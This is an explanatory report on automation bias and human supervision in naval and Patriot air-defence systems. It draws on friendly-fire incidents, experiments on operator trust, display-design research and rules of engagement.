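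Human error was almost entirely responsible for an accident on 2 October 1992. The American carrier USS *Saratoga* was exercising with allied ships in the Aegean when its tactical action officer (TAO) ordered a practice engagement with Sea Sparrow, a short-range missile. The operators thought the order was real. Naval Safety Command's *Shipboard Missile Firing Mishap* puts the order at about three minutes past midnight and the launch of two missiles at 00:04:41. When the TAO heard about the launch, he protested that it was "all an exercise". The missiles hit the Turkish destroyer *Muavenet* and killed five of its crew. The TAO had had about a minute and a half to stop the launch, longer than many real attacks would allow, but he did not know that his operators had misunderstood him.

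In February 2024 the German frigate *Hessen* fired at an American MQ-9 Reaper drone over the Red Sea. Press reports at the time said that the crew had first asked allied forces whose drone it was, and nobody had claimed it. The check was apparently reasonable, but it did not identify the drone as friendly. Business Insider reports that the missiles never reached the drone because the ship's radar malfunctioned.

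| Friendly target | Machine selected the wrong object | People acted on a wrong picture | Veto came too late |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Iwo Jima*, 1989 | Yes, falling wreckage | Not known | Almost no time for one |
| *Missouri*, 1991 | Yes, a chaff cloud | Not known | Almost no time for one |
| *Muavenet*, 1992 | No | Yes, operators took an exercise for a real attack | Yes, the TAO objected after launch |
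| A-6, 1996 | Yes, the towing aircraft | Probably, about whether the aircraft was clear | Almost no time for one |
| MQ-9, 2024 | Not known | Yes, the crew thought the drone was hostile | None reported |
| Tanker jet, 2024 | Not known | Yes, the crew took it for a missile | None before launch |
| Trailing jet, 2024 | Not known | Yes, the crew took it for a missile | Yes, no order for almost five minutes |

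People gave or carried out the firing order in every missile case in the table. This does not prove that an automatic system would have done better. Navies rarely publish cases in which crews prevented a wrong shot, and a machine with the *Gettysburg*'s faulty IFF data could have made the same mistake. But requiring a person to approve each shot would have changed nothing on the *Gettysburg*, where a person already did. For Phalanx, that requirement might have prevented the shots at the wreckage and the chaff, but it would also have slowed the defence against real missiles.

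## When do operators trust the system too much, and when too little?

A person who approves each shot can protect a friendly aircraft only if they sometimes disagree with the system and are usually right when they do. Kahn and colleagues distinguish two ways of relying on a system too much. An error of commission is following a wrong output, as when a tactical action officer (TAO) fires at a friendly jet because the display labels it hostile. An error of omission is failing to act because the system gave no alert, as when the TAO overlooks a missile that a drop-track doctrine has removed from the display.

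People can also ignore a system that is right. In a 1997 article, Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley gave these habits their standard names. *Use* is an operator's voluntary decision to switch automation on or off. *Misuse* is relying on it too much, and *disuse* is neglecting it, often after a run of false alarms. *Abuse* is when designers and managers automate a job without considering how well people can do the part left to them.

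A single wrong decision doesn't prove that an operator trusted the system too much (misuse) or too little (disuse), because even a sensible level of trust will sometimes lead to a mistake. Before judging the operator's trust, it helps to work out how much trust the system's label deserved.

### Two hundred tracks

Suppose a ship tracks 200 objects in a day, of which 2 are hostile. The system labels 95% of hostile objects correctly and wrongly labels 2% of the others as hostile. The numbers are invented, and the fractions in the table are averages over many such days.

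| | Labelled hostile | Not labelled hostile | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile tracks | 1.9 | 0.1 | 2 |
| Other tracks | 3.96 | 194.04 | 198 |
| All tracks | 5.86 | 194.14 | 200 |

The system labels 98% of tracks correctly, but only about a third of its "hostile" labels are right (1.9 of 5.86). Hostile tracks are so rare that a small error rate on harmless tracks produces most of the "hostile" labels.

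A crew that fired at every track labelled hostile would shoot at about two harmless aircraft for each real attacker. If a crew ignored the label after many false alarms, it would lose its warning of nearly every attack. Checking all 200 tracks by hand instead, at 20 seconds each, would take 67 minutes, compared with 2 minutes for the six labelled hostile. Crews can trust the absence of a "hostile" label far more than its presence, since only about one unlabelled track in 1,900 is an attacker.

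The crew does better by using the label to decide which tracks to check first. Suppose the crew's checks clear 90% of the harmless tracks labelled hostile and mistakenly clear 5% of the real attackers. About 82% of the remaining labelled tracks would then be real attackers. This improvement depends on the crew finding evidence other than the missing IFF reply, or whatever else produced the label.

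The "hostile" label also deserves more trust when more attackers are present. If 100 of the 200 tracks were hostile, the same system would label 95 attackers and 2 harmless tracks as hostile, so 98% of those labels would be right. Checking each one would take time that a crew under mass attack doesn't have. The level of trust that a crew correctly learns in one war can therefore be badly wrong in the next, even with the same equipment.

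### What experiments have found

Coco (2023) draws on psychological research in a study of war crimes law, *Exploring the Impact of Automation Bias and Complacency on Individual Criminal Responsibility*. He reports that people with an automated aid do better than people without one when the aid works, but worse when it is wrong, even if they are free to overrule it.

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick (1999) ran the main experiment behind this finding, in which students did a simulated flying task with or without an automated aid. When the aid failed to announce an event, the students using it responded only 59% of the time, while students without an aid responded to 97% of the same events. When the aid recommended a wrong action, students followed it about 65% of the time, although their instruments contradicted it and they knew the instruments were reliable.

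Students may be easier to mislead than professionals, but Coco describes similar behaviour among airline pilots, who relied too much on automatic engine-fire warnings even after learning that the warnings could be wrong. He also says people trust a machine more when they have less to do and when it has worked well for a long time. Making a combat system more reliable may therefore reduce the total number of errors but make the remaining ones harder for the crew to catch.

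Wang, Jamieson and Hollands (2009), in *Trust and Reliance on an Automated Combat Identification System*, studied an aid for soldiers that could recognise a friend but marked everyone else "unknown". Like a contact that gives no IFF reply, an "unknown" could be a friend whose equipment had failed. Participants relied on the aid more appropriately when the researchers told them how reliable it was. The new watch on the *Gettysburg* lacked this information about its IFF equipment.

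Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn (2024) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft in a national-security scenario, with advice labelled as coming from either a human or an AI. People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those with a little knowledge were the most prone to automation bias, which levelled off among people who knew more. This suggests that a short introduction to a combat system could leave a new operator more trusting than an untrained one, although the participants were not standing watch or responsible for a ship's safety during the experiment.

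Time pressure may matter too. In *Effects of Time Pressure on the Use of an Automated Decision Support*, Boussemart, Donmez and colleagues tested the hypothesis that people under time pressure rely more on automation to cope with the added work. The team included Mary Cummings, who led the Tomahawk experiments described earlier. Participants planned strikes by matching missiles to missions, and the researchers changed the time limits towards the end. In air defence, it would be hard to tell whether operators were relying on the system too much or had no alternative. If a TAO has 11 seconds, accepting the label may be the only way to act in time, and it would be unfair to call this a bias.

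None of these experiments tested a trained naval air-defence team at its own consoles, and trained people may not behave like volunteers. In *Leading the Convoy*, a military sample experienced the same simulated situation differently from a civilian one and made different decisions. Samotin (2026) compared 236 West Point cadets with a similar sample in a survey experiment, and describes the existing evidence on how armed forces interact with AI as limited. Cadets are closer to naval operators than the general public is, but they have not spent months watching real tracks. The experiments make it likely that naval operators are also prone to misuse, but they don't show how often a TAO would follow a wrong label.

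### Patriot in 2003

Some evidence about trained operators comes from wartime. Patriot crews had much the same choice of modes as Aegis crews, but according to Kahn and colleagues, Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default, and Army training emphasised rote drills. The Navy preferred to have people decide, assigned several qualified sailors to identify a track, and warned them in training that IFF might fail.

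John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, worked on the Patriot missile system for more than 35 years. His *Patriot Wars* (2017) traces Patriot's automatic mode to Safeguard, a 1970s American defence against nuclear missiles. Safeguard was meant to fight at the edge of space in a nuclear war, where a mistaken shot would have mattered little. Patriot had to work lower down, among aircraft that were harder to classify. When the Army first fielded Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use the automatic mode.

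This changed after the Gulf War of 1991, in which crews used Patriot's automatic mode against Iraqi Scud missiles. Hawley writes that the Army became complacent and then reduced its crews' training and experience. It may also have overestimated how well Patriot had worked. Bode and Watts recount official claims that Patriot had destroyed 79% of the Scuds launched at Saudi Arabia and 40% of those launched at Israel, whereas a congressional report put the overall rate below 9%.

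The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, counted nine engagements of ballistic missiles in the 2003 war, amid some 41,000 flights by coalition aircraft. The board thought Patriot's largely automatic operation would suit heavy missile attacks, but attackers in this war were even rarer than in the example of 200 tracks.

On 22 March a Patriot battery classified a British Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes on radars. The battery's criteria covered such missiles from all over the world, though they could have been limited to those Iraq was known to have. The aircraft gave no IFF reply. The crew had about a minute to act, and a 22-year-old second lieutenant fresh from training made the decision. The crew fired, killing both men in the Tornado. British investigators found that the US Army trained such crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the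 system. Three days later, a Patriot battery's radar locked onto an American F-16, and the pilot fired at the battery.

Commanders now wanted a second look before Patriot engaged anything, so they had batteries put their launchers on standby, which let a battery stay in automatic mode without being able to fire. On 2 April, radar interference produced a false ballistic missile track. The tactical director, an officer at the battalion's control centre, ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant only to prepare, but at least one battery was in automatic mode and fired as soon as a launcher was ready. There was no ballistic missile, and the interceptor hit a US Navy F-18, killing its pilot. Hawley believes the interceptor's own seeker found the aircraft.

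Automation bias explains the Tornado shootdown better than the F-18 shootdown. The crew that fired on the Tornado accepted a wrong classification. In the F-18 case, the tactical director had kept control over firing but gave it up by accident, because he either didn't know that the battery was in automatic mode or forgot what that would mean. An Army board recommended a reprimand because he had not stopped the engagement after launch. Hawley thought the recommendation was unfair and made with hindsight.

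The Air Force, which controlled the Patriot units, then barred them from firing, even in self-defence, without its specific permission. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for crews to ask. In less than two weeks, misuse of Patriot had led to near disuse. Hawley writes that the Air Force's decision took Patriot "out of the fight", and that luckily no more missiles came.

The Patriot record supports the view of Kahn and colleagues that an organisation can build in automation bias. Comparing Patriot with Aegis isn't a clean test of that view, though, because the two systems differ more than their lists of modes suggest. Hawley describes Patriot's automatic mode as nearly all-or-nothing, with few points at which operators could influence its logic, whereas an Aegis crew can narrow its doctrine statements. Patriot batteries also had many friendly aircraft overhead. And Navy crews still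 shot down Iran Air 655 and, from the *Gettysburg*, a friendly jet, despite the Navy's preference for human decisions.

Ding (2024) puts more weight on software. He argues that in both the *Vincennes* and Patriot cases, the choices of procurement officials and contractors were central to how software raised the risk of an accident, though he does not deny that people made errors. The classification criteria in the Tornado case support him. Better training might have made the lieutenant doubt the label, but he might not have faced the decision at all if the criteria had been better. Patriot's IFF also supports Ding's argument, because it had performed poorly in many training exercises before the war and no one had made a lasting repair.

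### Do supervisors have an impossible job?

Bode and Watts argue that such accidents are a predictable result of how air defence has developed. Engineers handed tasks to machines one upgrade at a time, until operators were left with a role that was "minimal but at the same time impossibly complex". The operator mostly watches and occasionally objects, but to object correctly, they must know how the system classifies tracks, where it tends to fail and what is happening outside, and combine all this within seconds.

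Their remedy starts with three things an operator needs besides a way to abort: an understanding of how the system selects targets, an understanding of the situation, and the ability to question the machine. The F-18 case supports the need to understand the system. The tactical director had authority and a working way to withhold fire, but did not foresee what his order would do.

After the 2003 accidents, an Army general asked how to keep crews alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley answers that people are very poor at this kind of monitoring, and that it is in many respects unreasonable to expect them to supervise a complex automated system reliably. In his experience, officials would claim that a weapon was under positive human control even when this meant little more than "a warm body at the system's control station".

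Defenders of these systems can point to ships they have saved. The *Gravely*'s Phalanx destroyed a missile about six seconds away, and Aegis crews fought off many other attacks in the Red Sea. Hawley, Mares and Giammanco wrote in *The Human Side of Automation* (2005) that modern air defence is too complex and its targets too fast to manage without automation. By 2017 Hawley was less optimistic about using automation safely, but he still favoured a high level of it against large salvos of ballistic missiles. He warned that operators who trusted the system too little in such an attack, and supervised it too closely, could be overwhelmed.

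This reply justifies the automation but does not answer most of the criticism. A Phalanx that stops a missile in its last six seconds saves the ship, but that is not evidence that anyone could have stopped the gun from making a mistake. But Bode and Watts studied accidents in detail, and we cannot learn from accidents how often supervisors succeed. The word "impossible" fits a badly trained Patriot crew that has one minute to decide and a misleading label, but it fits less well when a crew has seven minutes to judge a drone and can manoeuvre, call other ships and watch what the drone does.

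### Defences that crews did not use

US Navy Commander Christi Montgomery worries more about disuse. *Trust in the Machine* (Montgomery, 2019) opens with a fictional attack on the destroyer USS *Nitze* in the South China Sea. The captain has set Aegis to require an operator's permission to fire, as is normal in peacetime, and supersonic missiles hit the ship because the crew reacts too slowly. She argues that policymakers have overestimated both the time available and the quality of human judgement. The story illustrates the danger, but it can't show that automatic fire would have saved the ship. The crew sounds the alarm less than five seconds before the missiles hit, and if the radar detected them that late too, Aegis might not have had time to form a track.

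Two real attacks are more useful evidence. On 17 May 1987 an Iraqi aircraft fired two Exocet missiles at the frigate USS *Stark* in the Persian Gulf, killing 37 sailors. The crew had known about the aircraft well before it fired, but the ship's Phalanx was on standby, and they launched no chaff and fired no weapons. Setting Phalanx to automatic might not have been enough, because the superstructure may have blocked the gun's view of the missiles. In that case, the crew would also have had to turn the ship.

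On 14 July 2006 Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed movement, hit the Israeli corvette INS *Hanit* off Beirut with an anti-ship missile and killed four sailors. The *Hanit* carried a Phalanx and interceptor missiles, but at least some of her defences were switched off. According to published accounts, this was because Israeli intelligence had not warned the crew that Hezbollah had such a missile, and because an automatic system might have shot down one of the many Israeli aircraft flying nearby.

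Parasuraman and Riley's concept of disuse fits the *Hanit* only partly, and the *Stark* even less. Nothing suggests that the *Stark*'s crew had stopped trusting Phalanx after false alarms. They did not expect an Iraqi aircraft to attack an American ship. The *Hanit*'s crew apparently did worry about a mistaken shot, which was reasonable given what they knew. If none of the 200 tracks in the example were hostile, the system would still wrongly label about four of them hostile. A crew that is sure no missile will come therefore has good reason to switch automatic fire off. The decisive mistake on both ships was misjudging the enemy, and more trust in the equipment would not have corrected it.

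An accident caused by too little readiness can also push the next crew towards the opposite mistake, as the attack on the *Stark* may have done to the crew of the *Vincennes*.

### HMS *Gloucester* and the blip that came from the coast

On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, the British destroyer HMS *Gloucester* was protecting American ships off Kuwait. Lieutenant Commander Michael Riley, the ship's anti-air warfare officer, saw a new radar contact coming from the coast towards the battleship USS *Missouri*. American A-6 attack aircraft had been returning on much the same route at about the same speed, and they produced a similar radar echo. Riley believed almost at once that this contact was an Iraqi Silkworm anti-ship missile. The *Gloucester* shot it down with Sea Dart missiles about a minute and a half after the contact appeared.

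Riley couldn't fully explain how he had known. He thought the contact had accelerated as it left the coast, but the recording showed no acceleration. In *Sources of Power* (1998), Gary Klein, a psychologist who studies how experienced people make decisions, gives a more likely explanation. The missile flew lower than the A-6s, so radar echoes from the land hid it for longer, and it first appeared farther out to sea. Riley had watched many A-6s come home and may have noticed the difference without being able to name it.

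Riley added what a supervisor ideally should. He used a detail of the local pattern that a rule based on speed, course and echo would have missed, and he did it in time. During the same attack, the Phalanx on the *Jarrett* fired at the *Missouri*'s chaff.

The case is still weak evidence that navies should rely on such judgement. It is famous because Riley was right. If the contact had been an A-6, his confidence, which he could not explain, would have looked like the mistake on the *Vincennes*, where a crew also saw movements that the recording did not show. His skill came from watching the same aircraft on the same route day after day. An operator who has just joined a ship, or whose system labels every track, may never have that chance.

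## Which displays and divisions of work help a crew notice errors?

Michael Riley couldn't explain what was different about the Silkworm. A display that marked where each returning A-6 first appeared on radar might have shown him that the Silkworm had first appeared farther out to sea.

Tactical displays mostly show where each track is now and leave operators to remember the rest, so crews can miss several clues to an error. A single altitude figure, like the one shown on the *Vincennes*, doesn't reveal whether an aircraft is climbing or descending. An old IFF reply can look the same as a fresh one, and sailors on the *Gettysburg* said that old replies lingered on their screens. A "hostile" symbol doesn't show whether a person chose it after weighing the evidence or a doctrine statement applied it because one reply was missing. It also doesn't show whether the ship's IFF equipment is working.

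### The programme that followed the *Vincennes*

The US Navy began the Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS) research programme in response to the 1988 shoot-down. Two Navy centres ran it jointly, one for ocean systems in San Diego and one for training systems in Orlando, according to Riffenburgh's *Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS) Program Study* (1991).

Researchers first watched experienced officers handle simulated missions near a coast with their existing displays. *Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system* (Morrison, Kelly and colleagues, 1996) describes the mistakes. Officers confused track 7003 with track 7033, remembered a climbing aircraft as descending, and attributed one track's past behaviour to another. Some kept their first assessment of a track for the whole scenario, whatever they learned later. The crew of the *Vincennes*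 made similar mistakes under fire, but combat alone can't explain them, because these officers were in a simulator.

The researchers also studied how captains and tactical action officers (TAOs) judge a situation. In 87% of the relevant exchanges of information, the officers matched what they saw to a familiar pattern, and in 12% they built a story to explain facts that fitted no pattern. The team then built a prototype display to support both kinds of reasoning.

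To support pattern matching, the prototype plotted a track's height and distance over time, along with the range of its weapons and the ship's own. An officer could see that the track was climbing without having to remember earlier figures. Another panel compared the track's speed, height, emissions and other features with typical values for a threat and a non-threat, using coloured squares to show a fit, a misfit or missing data.

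A panel supported story building by listing the evidence for the current assessment, the evidence against it, and the assumptions an officer had to make to accept it. For example, to call a track a threat, an officer might have to assume that it carried a weapon, and could then send a friendly aircraft to check. *Decision Support for Tactical Decision Making Under Stress* (Hutchins, Kelly and Morrison) supports this design by citing earlier research on Army intelligence analysts, who were less prone to favour evidence for what they already believed when a display explicitly showed gaps in their knowledge.

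Hutchins and colleagues distinguish a command display, which tells the user what to do, from a status display, which shows the reasons. They mostly chose status displays because officers in earlier trials had wanted to see the raw data before deciding to engage. But the prototype also showed the computer's classification of threat or non-threat, so a hurried officer could read that and skip the reasons.

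Eight expert teams tested an early version in a simulator. Each team, built around a captain and a tactical action officer, ran two scenarios with its usual displays and two with the prototype added, for a total of 32 runs. The scenarios were peacekeeping missions in which many ambiguous tracks appeared in a short time.

| What the researchers measured | Effect of adding the prototype |
|---|---|
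| Critical contacts identified early and midway through a scenario | Significantly more |
| Critical contacts identified late in a scenario | About the same |
| Timely defensive action against imminent threats | Significantly more |
| Tracks warned or illuminated with radar | No difference |
| Spoken exchanges of sensor data | Significantly fewer |
| Share of talk that concerned critical contacts | No significant difference |

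Fewer spoken exchanges would help on a ship where, as on the *Vincennes*, officers acted on wrong spoken reports instead of the figures in front of them. A quieter team also has fewer chances to overhear and correct a colleague's mistake. In this test, however, teams mainly cut talk that relayed data, and they discussed what tracked aircraft or ships intended about as much as before.

Morrison and colleagues lacked the resources to test each panel separately, so nobody can tell from the results which one helped. They dropped the coloured squares from the next version because officers disliked them and didn't use them as intended. The revised design includes an arrow showing whether a track is climbing, level or descending, and gives the age of each alert instead of the time it occurred.

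The test offers only indirect evidence on wrongful shots, the problem that started the programme. It measured how well teams found threats and defended against them. Morrison and colleagues report the officers' opinions about wrongful shots but give no count of them. The officers thought the evidence panel would help prevent such shots, but they spent more time looking at the panels above it, which supported quick decisions.

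### Changes that people miss

People often miss a large change in a scene when something briefly interrupts their view or draws their attention elsewhere, which psychologists call change blindness. DiVita, Obermayer and colleagues tested for this on a combat display with eight objects in *Verification of the Change Blindness Phenomenon While Managing Critical Events* (2004). In nearly a third of the trials, participants needed two or more tries to identify the object that had changed. In 15% of trials, they made three wrong choices, after which they did no better than guessing.

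Operations rooms usually track more than eight objects, and several may change at once. In a study of a military map, *Detection of icon appearance and disappearance on a digital situation awareness display*, participants noticed a change 79.6% of the time when it happened alone and 69.3% of the time when two others happened with it. They noticed all three only 37% of the time. They also missed disappearing symbols more often than new ones, which is a reason to take extra care with doctrine statements that remove tracks from the screen.

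In *Recovery from Interruptions to a Dynamic Monitoring Task* (2005), St. John, Smallman and Manes tested several remedies in a simulated air-defence task. They divided 35 members of the public into five groups. Each participant watched about 50 aircraft for three 15-minute periods and reported changes that might matter, such as a turn towards the ship or a sudden drop in height. The screen went blank five times in each period, for 30 seconds or two minutes, while the aircraft kept moving.

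One group had only the map and a panel of current data. Another could replay the last interruption at 20 times normal speed. A third had a list that showed the time of each change, the aircraft involved and what it had done. Clicking an entry highlighted the aircraft on the map.

| Aid | Average time to report a change seen live | Average time to report a change made during an interruption |
|---|---|---|
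| Map and current data only | 17 seconds | 23 seconds |
| Replay | 22 seconds | 32 seconds |
| Change list | 1 second | 10 seconds |

*Getting Back Up to Speed* (St. John and Smallman, 2006) reports that participants with no aid missed up to 48% of the changes made during interruptions and 30% of those made while they were watching. Participants who had a list of changes missed none.

A fourth group saw red triangles on aircraft that had changed, and a fifth saw them only during a replay. The fourth group missed few changes but made more errors than any other group, because the triangles marked which aircraft had changed but not how, and many participants guessed.

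Replay was worse than no aid, yet people given the basic version kept using it about 30 times per period until the end of the experiment. This suggests that people can like a tool that slows them down, which is a reason to discount the high ratings that officers gave the TADMUS prototype.

The test favoured the change list, however, because participants had to report changes, which the list showed them. They didn't have to decide whether an aircraft was an attacker, and the list contained no false entries. Each group had only about seven people, none of them chosen for experience in air defence.

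On a warship, the list would also have to include reassuring changes to help the crew catch a mistaken "hostile" label. In the experiment, it recorded when aircraft dropped, sped up, turned towards the ship or left an airway, but not when they climbed, slowed down or turned away. The list could therefore show several alarming entries for an airliner just outside its airway and omit its steady climb, which would reinforce the suspicions of a crew that already suspected it.

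Designers can't write a rule for every change that will matter. *Enhancing change detection of the unexpected in monitoring tasks*, a paper on military surveillance, describes unexpected events as particularly hard to detect. A list of changes might make them even harder to detect if operators assume it is complete and stop searching the map.

Marking more things on the map is also a poor answer. St. John and Smallman report that red circles around changed aircraft made people 29% slower at finding critical changes than the change list did. Removing clutter may work better. In *Heuristic Automation for Decluttering Tactical Displays*, St. John, Smallman and colleagues gave 27 experienced US Navy users a realistic simulated air-defence task. The computer used fairly simple rules to rate each aircraft's threat and faded the symbols of the less threatening ones. St. John and Smallman report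 that performance improved substantially. This is stronger evidence than the test of the change list because the users knew the job.

Fading is safer than dropping a track, since a faded symbol stays on the screen. Its value depends on which error the crew needs to catch. In the earlier example of 200 tracks, fading everything without a "hostile" label would leave about six bright symbols, and the crew would find a correctly labelled attacker sooner. Fading would not help them see that about four of the six were harmless. It would also fade a real attacker on one day in ten, on average.

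### One silent aircraft on two displays

Suppose a friendly jet is returning to its carrier and the ship receives no IFF reply from it. An identification doctrine has labelled the track hostile. The jet is 20 nautical miles away and approaching at 500 knots, so it will reach the ship in 2 minutes 24 seconds. The table shows two ways to present this track.

| Item | Poor presentation | Better presentation |
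|---|---|---|
| Identity | Hostile | Hostile, set by a doctrine statement 4 minutes ago, not yet checked by a person |
| IFF | No reply | No reply to 5 queries, and none from 3 of the 6 aircraft that Link 16 shows as friendly |
| Height | 3,000 feet | 3,000 feet, down from 12,000 feet over 6 minutes |
| First detection | Not shown | 70 nautical miles away, 6 minutes ago |
| Friendly aircraft | Not shown | 7 in the air, 6 reporting by Link 16, 1 unaccounted for |
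| Assumptions behind "hostile" | Not shown | The ship's IFF works, and the missing friendly aircraft is somewhere else |

The poor presentation is accurate, but all of it points towards an attack. It gives a TAO no reason to doubt the label.

The IFF (identification friend or foe) line is the most important part of the better display. If one transponder in a hundred fails, and the failures are independent, three or more out of six would fail to reply in the same check about once in 50,000 checks. A fault on the ship is much more likely, so the jet's lack of a reply is weak evidence that it is hostile.

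From the history, the TAO can rule out a sea-skimming missile, which would not appear at 70 nautical miles and 12,000 feet. The TAO can't rule out a hostile aircraft, because a descent towards the ship suits an attack as well as a landing. Unlike the climb of Iran Air 655, this descent might make a friendly aircraft look more threatening. The better presentation doesn't prove that the jet is friendly, but it helps the TAO see the need to ask the carrier where the seventh aircraft is.

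This display would have addressed both false beliefs on the *Gettysburg*, that the IFF was working and that no friendly aircraft were in the air. It might still have failed that night, because Link 16 had performed poorly for weeks, and without it the computer would have had fewer known friends to compare. In that case, the display should show that it can't check the IFF, because the crew could take a blank space to mean that the IFF is working. A ship with eleven IFF faults a day also needs a threshold for the warning, because the crew will learn to ignore a warning that is always lit.

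The extra detail takes time to read. A TAO with more than two minutes can use all six lines, but one with 11 seconds can't, so the most important doubt has to appear beside the symbol itself, perhaps as "IFF unreliable". Cummings and colleagues describe the same difficulty with two displays for matching missiles to missions. In early tests, military users found that a detailed display created too much work, while a simpler graphical one left out detail they needed to understand the problem. A short warning that expands to show the full evidence is a reasonable compromise, although an officer under pressure may never expand it.

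### When the machine's share of the work changes

A good display can't help an operator who has no time to look at it. Adaptive automation is meant to solve this by giving the machine more of the work when the operator's load is high and returning it to the operator when the load falls. On a warship, the computer might take over routine identification during a raid and hand it back afterwards.

In the earlier example of an operator who is busy 90% of the time, a track waits three minutes on average. If the machine takes half the checks, the operator is busy 45% of the time and the average wait falls to about 16 seconds. Cummings and colleagues cite experiments in which adaptive automation improved performance and situation awareness and reduced workload.

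A designer has to choose what triggers a change in how much work the system does. A planned event is the simplest trigger. Someone supervising several drones has little to do while they cruise but a lot during a bombing run, so the system could take on more work when the run begins. The trigger could also be a clock, with the system switching some automation off for a while every hour to keep the operator alert. Both triggers can go wrong when something unplanned happens, and neither allows for the fact that some operators can handle much more work than others.

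A system can instead respond to the operator's performance, a model that predicts it, or physical signs of strain. Researchers on the Cognitive Cockpit project wanted to estimate a pilot's mental state from bodily measurements and shift tasks accordingly. Cummings and colleagues considered such measurements too noisy and too variable between people for operational use at the time.

A trigger based on workload can also cause work to pass back and forth between the operator and the machine. Suppose the machine takes half the checks whenever the operator is busy more than 70% of the time and returns them when the load falls below that. An operator's load would drop from 90% to 45%, so the machine would hand the checks back and the load would return to 90%. A designer can prevent this by letting the machine keep the checks until the load falls below, say, 30%. But then an operator who is busy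 50% of the time might or might not be responsible for identification, depending on what happened several minutes earlier.

That uncertainty is the most serious objection to adaptive automation in air defence. An operator may assume that the machine is checking a track when that task has already returned to the operator, or may mistake a label assigned by a rule for a colleague's judgement. The tactical director of the Patriot battery that shot down a friendly F-18 in 2003 failed to allow for the battery's mode when he ordered launchers to "ready", even though no automatic trigger had changed that mode. Automatic changes would give operators more modes to keep track of, and would come when operators were busiest.

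The crew could decide for themselves when to shift work to or from the computer. The captain would then know about each change and could announce it, but choosing the moment would add to a busy crew's work. Another option is to automate only some functions. If the computer takes over IFF queries and track sorting during a raid, a mistake about who is doing those tasks is less serious than a mistake about who is approving shots.

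The British government's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) explored such divisions of work in its Intelligent Ship project. *Human Autonomy Teaming in Naval C2* (Tate and Cooke, 2024) reviews the project's three phases. The project linked AI programs for air defence, navigation and engineering, and military advisers acted as their operators in a simulated naval scenario. The team assessed trust, ease of use and situation awareness qualitatively, so the review gives no error rates to compare with those from the American experiments.

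One of its findings closely resembles the problem of the silent transponder. When a program offered no recommendation, operators couldn't tell whether it had failed to find one or was still calculating, and this uncertainty affected their trust and situation awareness. A line reading "still calculating" or "no option found" would remove the doubt.

In its last phase, the project designed an air-defence team from scratch instead of adding programs to existing naval posts. Because the programs could recommend conflicting actions, the design included other programs to resolve the conflicts. This spares operators from settling every conflict themselves, but a display that shows only the winning recommendation could hide useful disagreements. If one program rates a track a threat and another doesn't, operators have a good reason to look at the track again.

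Tate and Cooke compare changing levels of automation with driver-assistance systems in cars, where drivers always need to know what they are responsible for. They want a clear policy on who changes the level and how, but leave open how and when a system should move between levels. They also think operators may need to take manual control in peacetime to stay aware and learn where the automation fails.

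Dstl's experiments didn't use realistic data, so they provide little evidence of how a team would cope with false tracks, lingering IFF replies or a failing data link. The TADMUS teams and the users of change lists and faded symbols also worked in simulators. Johnson and colleagues, who recommend more automation when time is short, relied on analysis and discussions with experts, not on trials with operators. The case for showing who or what controls each function therefore depends partly on evidence from accidents. The Patriot director needed to see, next to the launchers' status, that any launcher he made ready could fire without another order.

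## How do orders, training and tests keep a crew in control?

The Patriot director gave his order without taking into account a mode that somebody had set earlier. A warship's crew also works under decisions that other people made hours or weeks before, at headquarters, in the captain's cabin and at the consoles. Each decision widens or narrows what the machine is allowed to do, and a crew that misses a change may misjudge what its next order will trigger.

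### Free, tight and hold

Governments and senior commanders issue rules of engagement, which state when a force may shoot. *JP 3-01*, the US armed forces' manual on air and missile defence, says the commander of a joint force should approve these rules along with the criteria for identifying aircraft, including the settings for automatic identification.

An area air defence commander then sets the *weapons control status*, a short order that tells units how sure they must be before they fire. Under *weapons free*, they may engage anything not positively identified as friendly. Under *weapons tight*, the normal status, they may fire only at targets identified as hostile. Under *weapons hold*, they may fire only in self-defence or on orders from the proper higher authority.

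Suppose a friendly jet is returning with a failed transponder. Under weapons free, a ship may be allowed to shoot at it because nobody has identified it as a friend. Under weapons tight, the jet is safe until it is labelled hostile, which an identification doctrine can do without anyone's approval. Under weapons hold, it is safe unless the crew believes it is attacking. None of these orders would clearly have saved the jet that the *Gettysburg* shot down, because all three allow self-defence and the crew took the jet for a missile aimed at them.

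The commander can delegate authority to set the status, and different weapons and areas can have different statuses. Authority to engage can also depend on the type of target. In an example in *JP 3-01*, the lowest-level units may decide to engage cruise missiles, but the decision for enemy aircraft normally stays with a sector commander or higher. This suits the time available, since people may have less than a minute to respond to a missile. But a crew that mistakes an aircraft for a missile also gains the authority to shoot at it.

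Self-defence may or may not include defending others, depending on written instructions, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Point Defense of Air Bases* (2025). A destroyer captain under weapons hold could shoot at a missile heading for the ship, but would have to know those instructions before shooting at one heading for a nearby tanker.

US forces generally announce the weapons control status by voice and text chat rather than over the data link, so a change probably has no effect in Aegis until an operator makes a matching change there. If the commander goes from weapons free to weapons tight at 14:00, an Auto-Special statement that the crew wrote for weapons free could still be running at 14:05.

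### The captain's battle orders

Within these limits, the captain writes battle orders for the ship. *Battle Orders*, an old and undated slide from a US Navy course for future captains, says they should include the captain's philosophy for fighting the ship, the modes in which the crew should run the equipment, and the equipment conditions that would change the plan. They should also state how much latitude the tactical action officer (TAO) has to release weapons. The slide warns that the manuals for a class of ship are not always accurate for a particular ship. Another slide, *Fighting Notebook*, recommends adding a summary of the rules of engagement, threat timelines and a checklist for reconfiguring the combat system.

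The Surface Warfare Officers School reviews these orders first, according to its *Battle Orders*, and trainers later use a checklist to confirm that the orders exist and that the crew fights by them. Group commanders had reviewed only some ships' orders. *Battle Orders* says to expect the most thorough review from the ship's own watch teams. That is sensible because they know the ship, but they also have to tell their captain if the orders are bad.

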